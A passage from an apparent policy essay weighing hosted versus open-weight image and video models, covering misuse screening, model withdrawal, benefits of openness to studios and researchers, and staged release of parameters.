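| Screening fine-tuned versions | Covers every version on the host's service | Covers uploads to sites that screen |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Takes effect for everyone | Affects new downloads only |
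| Criminal law | Investigators may have the host's records | Investigators may have to rely on seized devices |

Hosting a model doesn't prevent all misuse, because filters make mistakes and a person who loses an account can switch to an open-weight model from another developer. Keeping a new model hosted therefore prevents only the additional abuse that releasing its weights would have made possible. That could be substantial if the model is much better than the available alternatives, and the study of video models suggests that misuse is concentrated in a few model families.

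Openness also has considerable benefits for users and researchers. A studio can adapt a model to its own style, keep unpublished designs on its own computers, and keep using the same version for years. With a hosted model, it has to accept the host's prices, rules and changes, and trust the host with its pictures.

Open weights also help outside researchers. The experiments that exposed the weaknesses of concept erasure needed models whose parameters anyone could change, and Gaussian probing needs access to a model's internal responses. A company could give selected researchers the same access to a hosted model, but it would decide who could examine its product and on what terms.

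Developers could also host a new model first, watch for misuse and release the parameters later, or license the parameters only to companies they have checked. Businesses would get many of the benefits of an open model, while hobbyists and independent researchers would have to wait or go without. The case for delay is strongest when a model is clearly better than the open ones at drawing realistic people, and weak when people can already download something nearly as good.
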